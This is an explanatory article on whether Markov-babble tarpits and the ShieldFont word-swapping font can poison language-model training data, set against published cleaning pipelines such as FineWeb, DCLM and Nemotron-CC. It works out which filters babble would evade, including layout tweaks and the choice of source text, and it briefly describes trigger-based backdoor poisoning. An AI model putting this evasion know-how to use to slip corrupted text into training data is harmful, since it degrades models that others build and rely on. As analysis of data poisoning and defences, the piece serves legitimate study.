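# Whether babble served to web scrapers can degrade language model training data

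## What tarpits serve and what a training pipeline does

A tarpit is a program that serves a web crawler an endless set of generated pages linking to one another. A crawler is a program, often a simple one, that downloads a page, then downloads the pages it links to, and repeats the process. Search engines use crawlers to find pages, and companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to gather training text.

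Crawlers can send a site heavy traffic. A crawler from Anthropic, which makes Claude, hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in one day, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but nothing enforces the request and some crawlers ignore it.

Some website owners have responded to scrapers with tarpits, many of which serve Markov babble, text that a program generates by choosing each word at random from those that followed the previous word or few words in a source text. Several of the people who write these programs hope that AI companies will train on the babble and end up with worse models. Whether that can happen depends on how companies turn crawled pages into training data and how noise in that data affects a model.

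### What the makers are after

The idea is older than language models. A reader of OSnews recalled a script from the 1990s that fed bogus pages to the bots spammers used to harvest email addresses. The best known of the new tarpits is Nepenthes, by a programmer who uses the pseudonym Aaron B. Its pages deliberately load very slowly, and every link on them leads to more of the same. Babble is optional. On the project page, quoted by OSnews, Aaron B offers it as something for crawlers to scrape and train on, "hopefully accelerating model collapse". Researchers use "model collapse" for the decline of models that train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. A Markov generator isn't a model of that sort, so Aaron B is using the phrase loosely and probably means only that models will get worse.

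404 Media reported that Aaron B also describes two uses unrelated to model quality. An owner can hide a site's real addresses among so many fake ones that a crawler probably never reaches the real content. An owner with bandwidth to spare can instead let the crawler run, to waste its operator's disk space and computing power.

Gergely Nagy modelled his own program, iocaine, on Nepenthes, but his account of its purpose has changed. When he published version 1.0 of iocaine (2025) on 1 March, he described it as "purely about generating garbage", with no attempt to slow crawlers down. In the current README, the introductory page for the program's code, he presents it as a defence that reduces the load on a server. He has kept the motto "The deadliest poison known to AI", and he ends by calling for AI poisoning to become the norm so that crawlers have nothing left to crawl. That hope concerns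 what companies can collect more than damage to their models.

In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Nagy explained how fake pages help defend his server. He used to answer unwanted crawlers with error codes, and some of them came back better disguised. When he served them pages that looked like successful responses, they behaved better. The fake pages also help him recognise bots. Each link on them contains a string that occurs nowhere else on his site, so a visitor who requests one must have got it from the maze, even if the visitor appears to be using an ordinary browser. Nagy calls these links "poisoned URLs", though the term does not refer to poisoning models. By his account, his server was handling about 260 requests a second at the time of the interview, and 99% of them came from trapped bots. These defences would work just as well if every AI company discarded the babble.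 Nagy also believes that the babble ruins models, for a reason examined later.

Other developers state their aims more plainly, and those aims differ. Supercazzola's developer wrote it "with the purpose of poisoning web scrapers" that ignore robots.txt. Spigot's developer calls it a "simple proof of concept" of an infinitely large website, reports more than 40,000 hits an hour, and mentions no wish to harm anyone's model. Thomas Kolb built Textmarkov (2025) because bots were overloading the server that hosts his code.

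Ars Technica reported on the tarpits in January 2025. Algorithmic Sabotage's *Sabot in the Age of AI* (2025) lists ten such tools from the same month. It describes konterfai as a "model-poisoner" that is meant to degrade language models, but Quixotic only as a tool that feeds fake content to scrapers. The group's *Trapping AI* nevertheless calls Quixotic, as used on the group's own website, a data poisoning mechanism, which suggests that an operator may want more from a tool than its maker promised. The United Nations University, which has no tarpit of its own, also counts degrading training datasets among the strengths of these tools.

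A tarpit should be slow if the aim is to waste a scraper's time, but fast if the aim is to poison training data. With the settings that Kolb suggests for Textmarkov, a server sends 512 bytes at once and then 5 bytes a second, so a page of 2,000 bytes takes about five minutes. Aaron B tells anyone who wants to do harm to set the delays as low as they can stand. Kolb also reduces the load on his processor by serving 15 requests in 16 from a fixed stock of stored pages. This keeps bots busy, but it is a poor way to get text into a training set because companies remove repeated pages.

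A tarpit can serve accurate text instead of poison. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced one called AI Labyrinth in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). A language model writes its pages in advance, and they contain real scientific information that is irrelevant to the protected site. Cloudflare chose real information to avoid adding to misinformation on the web. True text works as well as nonsense for wasting crawlers' resources and identifying them, which are Cloudflare's aims.

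### How Markov babble is made

The method takes its name from the mathematician Andrey Markov, though its use for text apparently goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as *Messing with Markov* notes. Two sentences are enough to show how it works:

> The cat watched the bird and the bird watched the sea. The sea carried the boat and the bird slept in the boat.

The program reads this source text and records which word follows which. It ignores capitals and treats the full stop as a word. "The" occurs eight times, followed by "bird" three times, "sea" and "boat" twice each, and "cat" once. The program divides each count by eight to get the probability that the word follows "the".

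| Word | What can follow it |
|---|---|
| the | bird (3/8), sea (2/8), boat (2/8), cat (1/8) |
| bird | and (1/3), watched (1/3), slept (1/3) |
| sea | carried (1/2), full stop (1/2) |
| boat | and (1/2), full stop (1/2) |
| cat | watched |
| watched, and, carried, in | the |
| slept | in |

To write a line, the program starts at some word, say "the", draws a follower with the odds in the table, moves to that word and draws again, until it reaches a full stop. One possible result is:

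> The boat and the sea carried the bird watched the cat watched the boat.

Every pair of neighbouring words in that line also occurs in the source. The line isn't coherent over longer stretches because, when the program reaches the second "watched", it has no record of the verbs it has already used.

The number of words a generator looks back is its order. The table above has order one. At order two the rows are pairs of words, and the line above becomes impossible, since only "bird" ever follows "and the". The source contains 15 different pairs from which the program can continue, and 11 of them leave it no choice. A run from "the cat" might now produce:

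> The cat watched the sea carried the boat and the bird slept in the boat.

This reads better, but after "watched" it copies the whole second sentence of the source word for word. At order three, only one point of choice remains, after "and the bird". At order four there is none, so the program can only reproduce the source.

A longer source text delays this but doesn't prevent it. Kolb recommends order two or three for Textmarkov and warns that higher settings will probably reproduce large stretches of a small source. According to its maker, Supercazzola turns Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* into 42,181 states (the rows of the table) with 65,106 transitions between them. That averages about 1.5 transitions per state, so there is often only one possible next word. By default, a Supercazzola page has seven links and three paragraphs, each with five sentences of up to 40 words. A crawler therefore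 gets at most 600 words of babble per page.

The tarpit's operator usually picks the source text. Nagy's demonstration site draws on *1984*, *Brave New World*, Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the script of *Bee Movie* and a short Hungarian poem. Aaron B supplies no source text with Nepenthes. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) pointed out that this was deliberate, so that every tarpit would look different and be harder to detect. The reader was replying to a claim that a small local model had learned to spot Nepenthes pages within a few iterations. Neither commenter offered any measurements. Changing the source text changes the vocabulary of the babble, but its sentences still have no meaning as a whole, and a filter could look for that.

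### From a crawled page to a trained model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

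The measure of success is the next-token loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of predictions and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and measures how poorly a given model predicts a text.

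The order-one table can serve as a tiny language model, with whole words for tokens. When it predicts everything after the first word of "The cat watched the sea.", it gives "cat" a probability of 1/8, "watched" 1, "the" 1, "sea" 1/4 and the full stop 1/2. Their product is 1/64, so the average loss over the five predictions is ln 64 divided by 5, or about 0.83, and the perplexity is about 2.3. This means the table's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely words.

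A language model can use thousands of tokens of context, but on a page of order-two babble, only the last two words help predict the next one. The best a model can do when training on that page is imitate the generator's table. It would learn some ordinary English usage, because the short phrases come from a real book, but it would also learn, wrongly, that earlier words don't matter. If babble does harm a model, this is the most likely way, and only experiments can show whether the false lesson carries over to ordinary pages.

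Before any of this can happen, the page has to get into the training set. A company typically extracts the plain text from the downloaded page, identifies its language, drops pages from blocklisted addresses, and applies quality filters (rules or models that keep or discard each page). It also removes pages and passages that repeat others (deduplication). Then it mixes the remaining text with other sources, such as books and code, and splits everything into tokens. A tarpit's survival rate is the share of its served pages that make it through all of these steps.

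Some pages may never reach the first step. Heise's *Nepenthes* recounts a Hacker News discussion in which one participant objected that modern crawlers take only a fixed maximum number of pages from any one site. Aaron B replied that his access logs show even Google's crawler in the trap. Both can be right, since a crawler with a limit of a million pages per site would still leave a great many log entries before it stopped.

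### Three things that "poisoning" can mean

People on both sides of the dispute use one word for outcomes that need quite different evidence.

In the mildest case, the crawler fails to collect the site's real text, which counts as a success even if no model changes. There is decent evidence that crawlers collect fake pages in bulk. Bruce Ediger, a blogger, served generated junk to Meta's crawler, whose requests rose to 270,000 addresses over two days in May 2025, according to Slashdot's *While Meta Crawls the Web for AI Training Data*. After about three months he worried about the cost and switched to error pages, and the crawler took another five months to stop. A page limit of the kind described on Hacker News would even help a site's owner if the crawler used it up on junk.

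The second outcome is untargeted degradation, in which the model gets worse in general. The Nepenthes page uses "model collapse" to mean this.

Targeted poisoning is the third. Someone adds documents built to teach a model one chosen behaviour or false belief. The behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, the trigger. (There is a separate route that bypasses training. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* also covers the poisoning of retrieval systems, which fetch pages while a chatbot is composing its answer.)

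Nagy's argument that iocaine ruins models confuses the last two. He told Open Source Security that research, he thought by Anthropic, had shown how 200 or so poisonous pages among a million could "kill the training completely". He was answering about 30 million requests a day with garbage, with a record of 70 million, so he concluded that any model trained on his maze must be ruined. The research he seems to have in mind used about 250 documents, all designed to teach a model the same hidden behaviour. Markov pages have no trigger and no common lesson, only many unrelated chance patterns, so the small number from that research can't simply be applied to them. The 30 million figure also counts pages served, and it is unknown how many of those anyone trained on.

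Babble can make a model worse in general only if some of it survives cleaning, enough survives to form a noticeable noise share (the fraction of training tokens that are meaningless text), and training on that share does damage. A Slashdot commenter questioned the first condition, pointing out that quality filtering comes after crawling and that, a year after the first news of such tools, nobody had shown that they had made any model worse. The lack of a demonstrated effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outsiders can't see what a company's model would have been like without the babble.

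The conditions also depend on each other. An OSnews reader who had written a similar program thought a simple pattern-matching rule could detect every page Nepenthes generates. More realistic text would be harder to detect, but it would also do less harm in training. Raising the order of a Markov chain has the same problem, because it makes the sentences look more like English only by copying longer stretches from a real book.

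## How published cleaning pipelines would treat Markov text

OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and the leading laboratories do not publish their full cleaning pipelines. Developers often treat the details as trade secrets, according to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Anyone can download Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but their makers describe the training data only in coarse terms, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) note in *DataComp-LM*. Outsiders therefore have to rely on open datasets with published cleaning methods. Most of these start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots dating back to 2007.

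Open-dataset developers tested many of their cleaning steps by training models on the output and comparing the models' scores. They used ordinary web pages, so how a step would treat Markov babble mostly has to be inferred from what the step measures.

The test case is a default Supercazzola page generated from *Frankenstein* with a Markov chain of order two. It has 15 sentences in three paragraphs, up to 600 words, and seven links.

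### Addresses, text extraction and language

A pipeline can reject some pages by their addresses alone. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspect words in the address. FineWeb, an English dataset from the company Hugging Face, uses a list called UT1 to remove adult sites. The pipeline for a small German-first model, described in *From Data to Device* (2026), also used this list to remove advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. A tarpit usually runs on an ordinary website, and there is no reason for such a list to include it. The test page should therefore pass, though this is an inference and would no longer hold if a company noticed the trap and blocked the host. Blocking the host would also exclude the site's real pages from the company's data, which is what many of these owners want.

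The pipeline for Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, also removes pages with duplicate URLs (*Dolma*, 2024). Every link in a tarpit leads to a new URL, so this step should remove none of the tarpit's pages.

Next, a program extracts the text from the page's code and tries to leave out menus and other clutter. One such program, jusText, also drops pages that lack very common words like "the" and "of" (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*). Babble contains these words about as often as its source does, so it should pass. Whether the extractor keeps the seven links matters more, because some later rules count short lines.

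To select English pages, many pipelines use fastText, a small, fast program that classifies text by the words and pieces of words in it. A page needs an English score of at least 0.65 for FineWeb, 0.5 for Dolma and 0.3 for Nemotron-CC (Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024). Babble from *Frankenstein* should score about as well as the novel because it consists of English words. Nagy's demonstration maze, which mixes a Hungarian poem into English books, might score slightly lower. This step removes 61.69% of Dolma's web pages by size and about half of RefinedWeb's documents, but it should remove almost no English babble.

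### Rules about form

Rule-based filters count things such as words, lines and punctuation marks. Many of today's rules derive from two sets. Google's researchers wrote one for C4, the dataset used to train T5, and DeepMind's wrote the other for MassiveText, the dataset used to train Gopher. The table compares the test page with some of these rules and with FineWeb's additions, assuming that the extractor has removed the links and that each paragraph ends in a full stop.

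| What the rule measures | What it removes | Test page |
|---|---|---|
| Words that contain a letter | Dolma: pages with under 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | Dolma: pages with over 30% | 0% |
| Lines that end in closing punctuation | C4: every line without it. Dolma: pages where over half the lines lack it. FineWeb: pages where 12% of lines or fewer have it | 100% |
| Characters in repeated lines | Gopher: pages with 20% or more. FineWeb: 10% or more | 0% |
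| Lines under 30 characters | FineWeb: pages with 67% or more | 0% |
| Number of sentences | C4: pages with fewer than three | 15 |
| Fixed strings | C4: pages with "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket | None, unless the source has them |

The last column is inferred, though the inferences are fairly safe. Babble has much the same word lengths, common words and punctuation as its source text, and none of these rules checks whether the parts of a sentence fit together.

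C4 bans "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a layout, to filter out meaningless text. The rule works because the dummy text nearly always contains those two words. Penedo and colleagues found that the rule removed less than 0.5% of tokens. Babble has no fixed phrase to match, since its vocabulary changes with each new source text.

The page's layout could still get it filtered out. If the extractor keeps the seven links as separate lines, seven of the page's ten lines would have fewer than 30 characters. That share, 70%, is just over FineWeb's limit of 67%. The page would then also fail Dolma's punctuation rule, because more than half its lines would lack closing punctuation. But FineWeb's extractor leaves fewer menus in its output than Common Crawl's ready-made text contains, so it would probably remove the links. A tarpit's operator could also get under FineWeb's limit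 by adding a fourth paragraph, which would lower the share to 7 of 11 lines, or 64%.

A very small source text is a bigger handicap. A 600-word page built from the two sentences about the cat and the bird has only 15 different word pairs, so each would occur about 40 times. Gopher's rules against repetition should catch that page but not babble from a novel, which repeats itself about as much as the novel does.

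The FineWeb paper chose its own filtering rules by measuring more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse set of pages and looking for values that were more common in the worse set. The three rules it kept together removed about 22% of tokens. The same method could produce a rule against babble only if one of the statistics separated babble from prose. Most of them concern layout and repetition, so this seems unlikely for babble generated from a long source text.

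There is evidence that incoherent text gets past rules like these. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used the language model GPT-4o mini to label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model could create its own labels for bad lines, and "incoherent content" became one of the 50 most common. After the researchers cleaned up the labels, 14% of lines counted as low quality. They didn't establish how many of the incoherent lines were machine-made.

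A readability formula does little better. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM dataset that uses one as part of its filtering. The formula adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. A higher result means harder text. The two source sentences about the cat and the bird have 23 words, 14 of them short, which gives 37/2, or 18.5. The order-one line generated from them ("The boat and the sea carried the bird watched the cat watched the boat") has 14 words, eight of them short, and scores 22. By this measure the nonsense is only a little harder to read than the original. Over many sentences the gap should shrink, because the generator produces full stops about as often as the source does.

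### Deduplication

The simplest kind of deduplication removes exact copies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent pipeline that computes an MD5 hash of each page's text, a short code that changes if a single letter does, and that kept 97 billion documents with different codes. Freshly generated babble would survive this step. If a site serves pages from a fixed stock, as Kolb mostly does with Textmarkov, only the first copy of each page would survive.

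Many pipelines use MinHash to find nearly identical pages. FineWeb's version lists every run of five consecutive words on each page. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages.

Comparing the lists for every pair of pages would take too long, so the program uses a shortcut. A hash function turns each run into a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Any of the runs on the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two pages end up with the same one with probability s. FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of that is:

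P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This gives 56% for a similarity of 0.7, 77% for 0.75, 92% for 0.8 and 98.8% for 0.85. For a worked example, compare a sentence from the source text with the order-two babble it produced:

> The sea carried the boat and the bird slept in the boat.

> The cat watched the sea carried the boat and the bird slept in the boat.

The first line has eight five-word runs and the second has 11. All eight also occur in the second line, so s is 8/11, or about 0.73. Then s⁸ is about 0.078, and P is 1 − 0.922¹⁴, or about 68%. If these were whole pages, FineWeb would probably discard one of them.

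Two pages of babble from a novel have much less in common. Each has about 600 runs. Suppose they share 60, which is probably more than an order-two chain would produce. Then s is 60/1,140, or about 0.05, and the chance of a match is less than one in a billion. The pages would have to share about 490 of their 600 runs to have an even chance of matching. Fresh pages from the same tarpit therefore need not count as near-duplicates, although this calculation rests on an assumed overlap, not a measured one.

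Other pipelines use a Bloom filter, a compact record of the items already processed, to compare each page with everything that came before it. This is more likely to remove a tarpit's text. *FLUX* (2026) describes a version that splits each paragraph into overlapping runs of words and discards the paragraph if more than 80% of its runs are already on record. If it discards enough paragraphs, it discards the whole page too. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), the filter used for DCLM, the dataset that Li and colleagues built, works in much the same way.

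A Markov table can produce only a limited number of different short runs of words. Supercazzola's table for *Frankenstein* has 65,106 transitions, so it can produce only that many runs one word longer than the chain's order. A few hundred pages would include most of them, and a filter that checked for repeated runs of this length would then reject nearly every new paragraph. A filter that used longer runs would reach that point much later, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible runs. How much babble such a filter would stop depends on the length of its runs and on how much of the crawl shares one record of earlier runs.

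Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb also remove passages that repeat word for word. GneissWeb's threshold is 50 tokens, or about 40 words. Two pages of babble that reach the same passage will keep matching only while the generator makes the same choices on both. If it has two equally likely options once every ten words, the pages will match for 40 words one time in 16, compared with about one time in a million if it has two options at every second word. High-order babble has fewer of these choices, so this step should remove more of it than of low-order babble, because more of it will match other babble or any copy of the source book in the crawl.

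Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication can remove better text than it keeps. When they removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots together, newest first, the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. For a snapshot from 2013, they trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text (after deduplicating it separately). The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because people copy and repost good pages more often than bad ones. Deduplicating each snapshot on its own led to better models, so the team adopted that method for FineWeb. This result concerns ordinary junk, but fresh babble from a tarpit is also unique, which gives it the same advantage in deduplication.

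### Perplexity filters

CCNet, an older pipeline for Common Crawl, includes a filter that comes closer to measuring whether a text makes sense. The filter uses a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia, which predicts each word from the four before it, based on how often such sequences occurred in the training text. When a five-word sequence is missing from the model, it relies on shorter sequences and usually assigns the word a lower probability. CCNet keeps pages with low perplexity.

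The sentences about the cat and the bird can show which babble such a filter catches. A 3-gram model built from these two source sentences predicts each word from the previous two, with the same probabilities as an order-two generator. If a sequence of three words doesn't occur in the source, the model takes the probability from the order-one table and multiplies it by 0.4 as a penalty. (Real models use more refined formulas.) For example, only "bird" follows "and the" in the source. When the order-one babble continues "and the" with "sea", the model uses the probability of "sea" after "the", which is 2/8, giving 0.4 × 2/8 = 0.1.

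Here are the perplexities from the third word of each line onwards, with the closing full stop counted as a word:

| Text | Sequences of three not in the source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Source: "The sea carried the boat and the bird slept in the boat." | 0 of 11 | 1.33 |
| Order two: "The cat watched the sea carried the boat and the bird slept in the boat." | 0 of 14 | 1.32 |
| Order one: "The boat and the sea carried the bird watched the cat watched the boat." | 4 of 13 | 2.65 |

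The order-one babble has twice the perplexity of the source, while the order-two babble scores as well as the source. A 3-gram model cannot distinguish order-two babble from prose because every sequence it checks comes from real text. For the same reason, CCNet's 5-gram model could detect babble of orders one to three, including Kolb's recommended settings of two and three, but would have little basis for distinguishing order-four babble from prose.

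A real filter would have a smaller margin between genuine prose and babble than this example suggests, because it would be trained on Wikipedia, and much of the original *Frankenstein* differs from that text. Its threshold has to be loose enough to admit unusual but genuine prose, so some low-order babble would probably get through too.

Few recent pipelines depend on a perplexity filter. Nemotron-CC retains one, trained on Wikipedia and books, but applies it only to pages that its classifiers rate poorly. Su and colleagues restricted it because it and the rule-based filters together removed 18.1% of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated highly. RedPajama-V2, an open dataset of 30 trillion tokens, comes with CCNet's quality labels. FineWeb and the final version of DCLM have no perplexity filter.

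For DCLM, Li and colleagues tested a filter that should have been better at catching babble. It used a small neural language model with 154 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which can take in far more than four previous words. Models trained on the pages it selected scored 29.0 on a group of 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on a simpler classifier's selection scored 30.2, and the team chose the classifier.

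### Quality classifiers

That classifier is another fastText model. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half examples of good text and half random web pages that had already passed RefinedWeb-style cleaning. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, and from popular answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. The classifier has a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It averages the lists for all the words and pairs on a page and computes a score from the average. DCLM keeps the top 10% of documents.

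Averaging discards all information about word order beyond the pairs. Even an order-one Markov generator, if it runs for long enough, uses each word and each pair about as often as its source does. For example, "the" makes up eight of the 23 words in the cat text, and it would make up about the same share of a long stretch of babble. A page of babble should therefore get roughly the same score as a page of its source, at any order, though this is an inference from how the classifier works. Training the classifier on examples of babble wouldn't change much. It could learn the vocabulary of a particular source text, but it still couldn't detect that the sentences make no sense.

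Markov text may still be rejected even if it scores about as high as its source. The test page would probably fail because *Frankenstein* doesn't resemble a helpful answer on Reddit, and a page of the real novel would probably fail for the same reason. A tarpit's text would have a better chance if the operator generated it from forum explanations. The outcome also depends on what a company counts as good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a classifier like that would be more likely to accept a scrambled novel.

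Penedo and colleagues selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb using a classifier that takes whole passages as input. They first had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They ran those pages through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the rating from those numbers. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more.

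Under the rating instructions, a page can earn its second point even if it has an "incoherent writing style", but it must be coherent to earn the third. Llama 3 should therefore have given babble at most 2, even if the babble was made from a textbook. The formula is less certain to do the same, because embeddings mostly reflect a passage's topic, and babble made from a biology textbook is still about biology. The formula also makes mistakes on ordinary pages. At the threshold of 3, its F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that are right with the share of suitable pages it finds, was 82%. FineWeb-Edu would probably exclude most babble, but this too is an inference.

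The main reason to prefer a classifier that counts words is that one did well in DCLM's tests. Filtering with fastText, which counts words, led to a score of 30.2, compared with 27.5 with no such filter, 28.6 when Li and colleagues asked a language model whether each page was helpful, and 27.2 with a classifier based on embeddings. Saving computing time matters less, since scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with a slower classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, less than a tenth of what the team spent on training test models. DCLM's tests used ordinary web pages, among which babble is presumably rare, so a team that picks its filter this way has no reason to notice that fastText can't recognise babble.

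Nemotron-CC combines both types of classifier, using two based on embeddings and DCLM's fastText model. Each classifier ranks all pages and sorts them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a page's final score is the highest of its three numbers. Su and colleagues combined the classifiers to find more good text, because the classifiers often disagree. In one snapshot, only 10% of the pages rated highly by FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier were rated highly by both.

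Under this rule, babble needs a high score from only one classifier. If a page of scrambled forum answers got a 19 from the fastText model and a 2 from each of the others, its final score would be 19, the top category. It would also skip the filtering rules and the perplexity filter, which Nemotron-CC applies only to pages with low ratings. A page with a low score may still stay in the dataset, since the lowest of its five categories holds 402 billion tokens, or 9% of the real text. Nvidia also had a language model rewrite low-rated pages in the style of Wikipedia, and other researchers have since tried this on distorted text.

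DCLM's classifier is still in common use. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to score pages at web scale. Blu-WERP also ends with a fastText classifier. Gowtham and colleagues added that classifier because much of the text that survives the earlier steps is grammatical but shallow. The Beam pipeline has separate classifiers for general English, science and code, but none for mathematics, so babble made from a mathematics textbook might end up among the mathematical pages and avoid this step.

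### How much of a crawl each pipeline discards

The pipelines start their counts at different points, so the shares in this table aren't directly comparable. The figures for Ai2's Olmo 3 models come from *Olmo 3* (2025) and cover only the web pages in their training data.

| Dataset | Before | After | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion | 98% |
| Olmo 3, web pages | 252.6 billion documents | 9.8 billion | 96% |
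| FineWeb-Edu | 15 trillion tokens (FineWeb) | 1.3 trillion | 91% |
| FineWeb | 36 trillion tokens, after address, language and Gopher filters | 15 trillion | 58% |
| GneissWeb | 15 trillion tokens (FineWeb) | 10 trillion | 33% |
| Nemotron-CC, trial of rules and perplexity filter on 13 snapshots | 1.8 trillion tokens | 1.38 trillion | 24% |

The RefinedWeb paper reports how much each step removed. About half the documents were removed because they weren't in English, 24% of the remainder for low quality, and another 12% as duplicates. For C4, the best indication of how much its rules remove is a test by Penedo and colleagues on a snapshot they had already filtered and deduplicated. The closing punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of tokens, so they left it out of FineWeb. The other rules together removed about 7%.

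These shares don't measure the chance that a page of babble would be removed, because much of the loss consists of pages in other languages, repeated pages, and menus or fragments, and fresh English babble is none of those. In Olmo 3, the address, language and rule-based filters removed 84.6% of documents, and deduplication then cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.8 billion. The test page could plausibly get through all of these steps. In most recent pipelines, whether it was kept would then depend on a final classifier that keeps perhaps one page in ten. The operator's choice of source text could affect that result more than the fact that the page is nonsense.

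## Tests of distorted text against real quality filters

None of the tarpit makers or pipeline papers discussed so far reports a result for Markov babble run through a quality filter. Two sets of tests from 2026 ran other kinds of altered text through the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, which scores web pages for educational value. In one, two designers replaced words so that sentences became false or absurd. In the other, two researchers in Warsaw kept the facts and changed only the style.

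### A font that hides the real words

ShieldFont is a free web font by the designers Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype. Visitors to a page that uses it see the author's text, but the page's source code, which most crawlers collect, contains different words. In an example from *ShieldFont Explained* (Lisickis, 2026), the source code contains "The knight rode his engine into battle", but visitors see "horse" instead of "engine".

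The trick relies on ligatures. Many fonts include a table of letter sequences to draw as a single shape, such as "f" followed by "i". ShieldFont's table contains whole words, so a browser displays "engine" as "horse". Before publishing, the author runs a program that replaces "horse" with "engine" in the text.

The dictionary contains roughly 12,000 word pairs, according to Lisickis. Each word has exactly one partner, so the font can reverse every swap, and both words come from the same grammatical pool. The roughly 250 pools are narrow. SoylentNews' *Open source project fools AI scrapers with poisoned font* quotes an example from the makers' white paper, in which a plural abstract noun about communication can only replace another such noun. Articles, pronouns, prepositions and all forms of "be", "have" and "do" stay the same. Seneda and Abrucio also avoided pairing synonyms or opposites,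 because a scraper's operator could undo a consistent swap of that kind. On average, the font replaces 24.5% of all words and 45.8% of the words that carry meaning, according to the Russian article *Новый шрифт показывает людям нормальный текст, а ИИ-скрейперам — его искажённую версию* (2026).

ShieldFont's output is stranger than the example of the knight. Its *Live demo* includes a paragraph as a crawler would receive it, and the last sentence begins "This post is about why I beefed microwaving that". The paragraph also contains "into a overview", because the program changes nouns but leaves articles alone. Each word is the right part of speech for its position, but the paragraph is obviously not ordinary English.

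A company that wanted the real words could get them. The font has to reach the reader's browser, so anyone can download it and read its table. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* reports that Seneda and Abrucio did this with their own font and recovered every pair without error. A company could also run text recognition on a screenshot of the page, which the makers estimate would cost 5 to 13 times as much as downloading the code. They describe the font as a way to make scraping more expensive, not to prevent it. They also reviewed six published pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, RefinedWeb, C4, The Pile and Dolma) and found that all extract text without opening pages in a browser. Those pipelines would therefore take in the altered words.

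### How much of the altered text passed

Lisickis reports that the makers' first dictionary raised the perplexity of pages by 1,076%, and every page failed the filters. The current dictionary raises it by 121%, below the limit of roughly 150% that the makers give for every filter they tested.

These percentages are easier to interpret as next-token loss. A rise of 1,076% multiplies perplexity by 11.76, which adds ln 11.76, or about 2.5, to the average loss. A rise of 121% multiplies it by 2.21 and adds about 0.79. If each word is one token and all the extra loss falls on the replaced words, which make up 24.5% of the text, each replaced word adds 0.79/0.245, or about 3.2. The model therefore gave it about 1/25 of the probability it gave the original word. The real gap is probably smaller, since a wrong word also makes the words after it harder to predict. If the first dictionary replaced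 the same share of words, the same calculation gives each replacement a probability more than 20,000 times lower than the original word's.

Keeping perplexity under the limit didn't get most pages into the dataset. Among pages that would have passed a strict public filter in their original form, which TechSpot identifies as FineWeb-Edu, 9.70% still passed after the swap. A likely reason is that FineWeb-Edu doesn't measure perplexity. Its classifier scores how much a passage resembles a school lesson, using a numerical summary of the passage's content, and the font replaces nearly half the words that determine what a passage is about.

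Some press reports make the tests sound broader or more successful than they were. The Russian article reports that over 90% of pages were rejected in tests on six public scraping systems. Lisickis mentions six pipelines only when discussing text extraction, so the figure probably comes from FineWeb-Edu alone. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* correctly reports that the altered text "could survive filtering", but omits how rarely it did.

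Creative Bloq and TechSpot also report that 55.8% of altered passages no longer made the original factual claim, but the share ranged from 31.1% to 55.8% depending on which collection of texts the makers used. In the least affected collection, more than two-thirds of the passages still made their original claim with about a quarter of their words replaced, presumably because the claim often didn't depend on those words.

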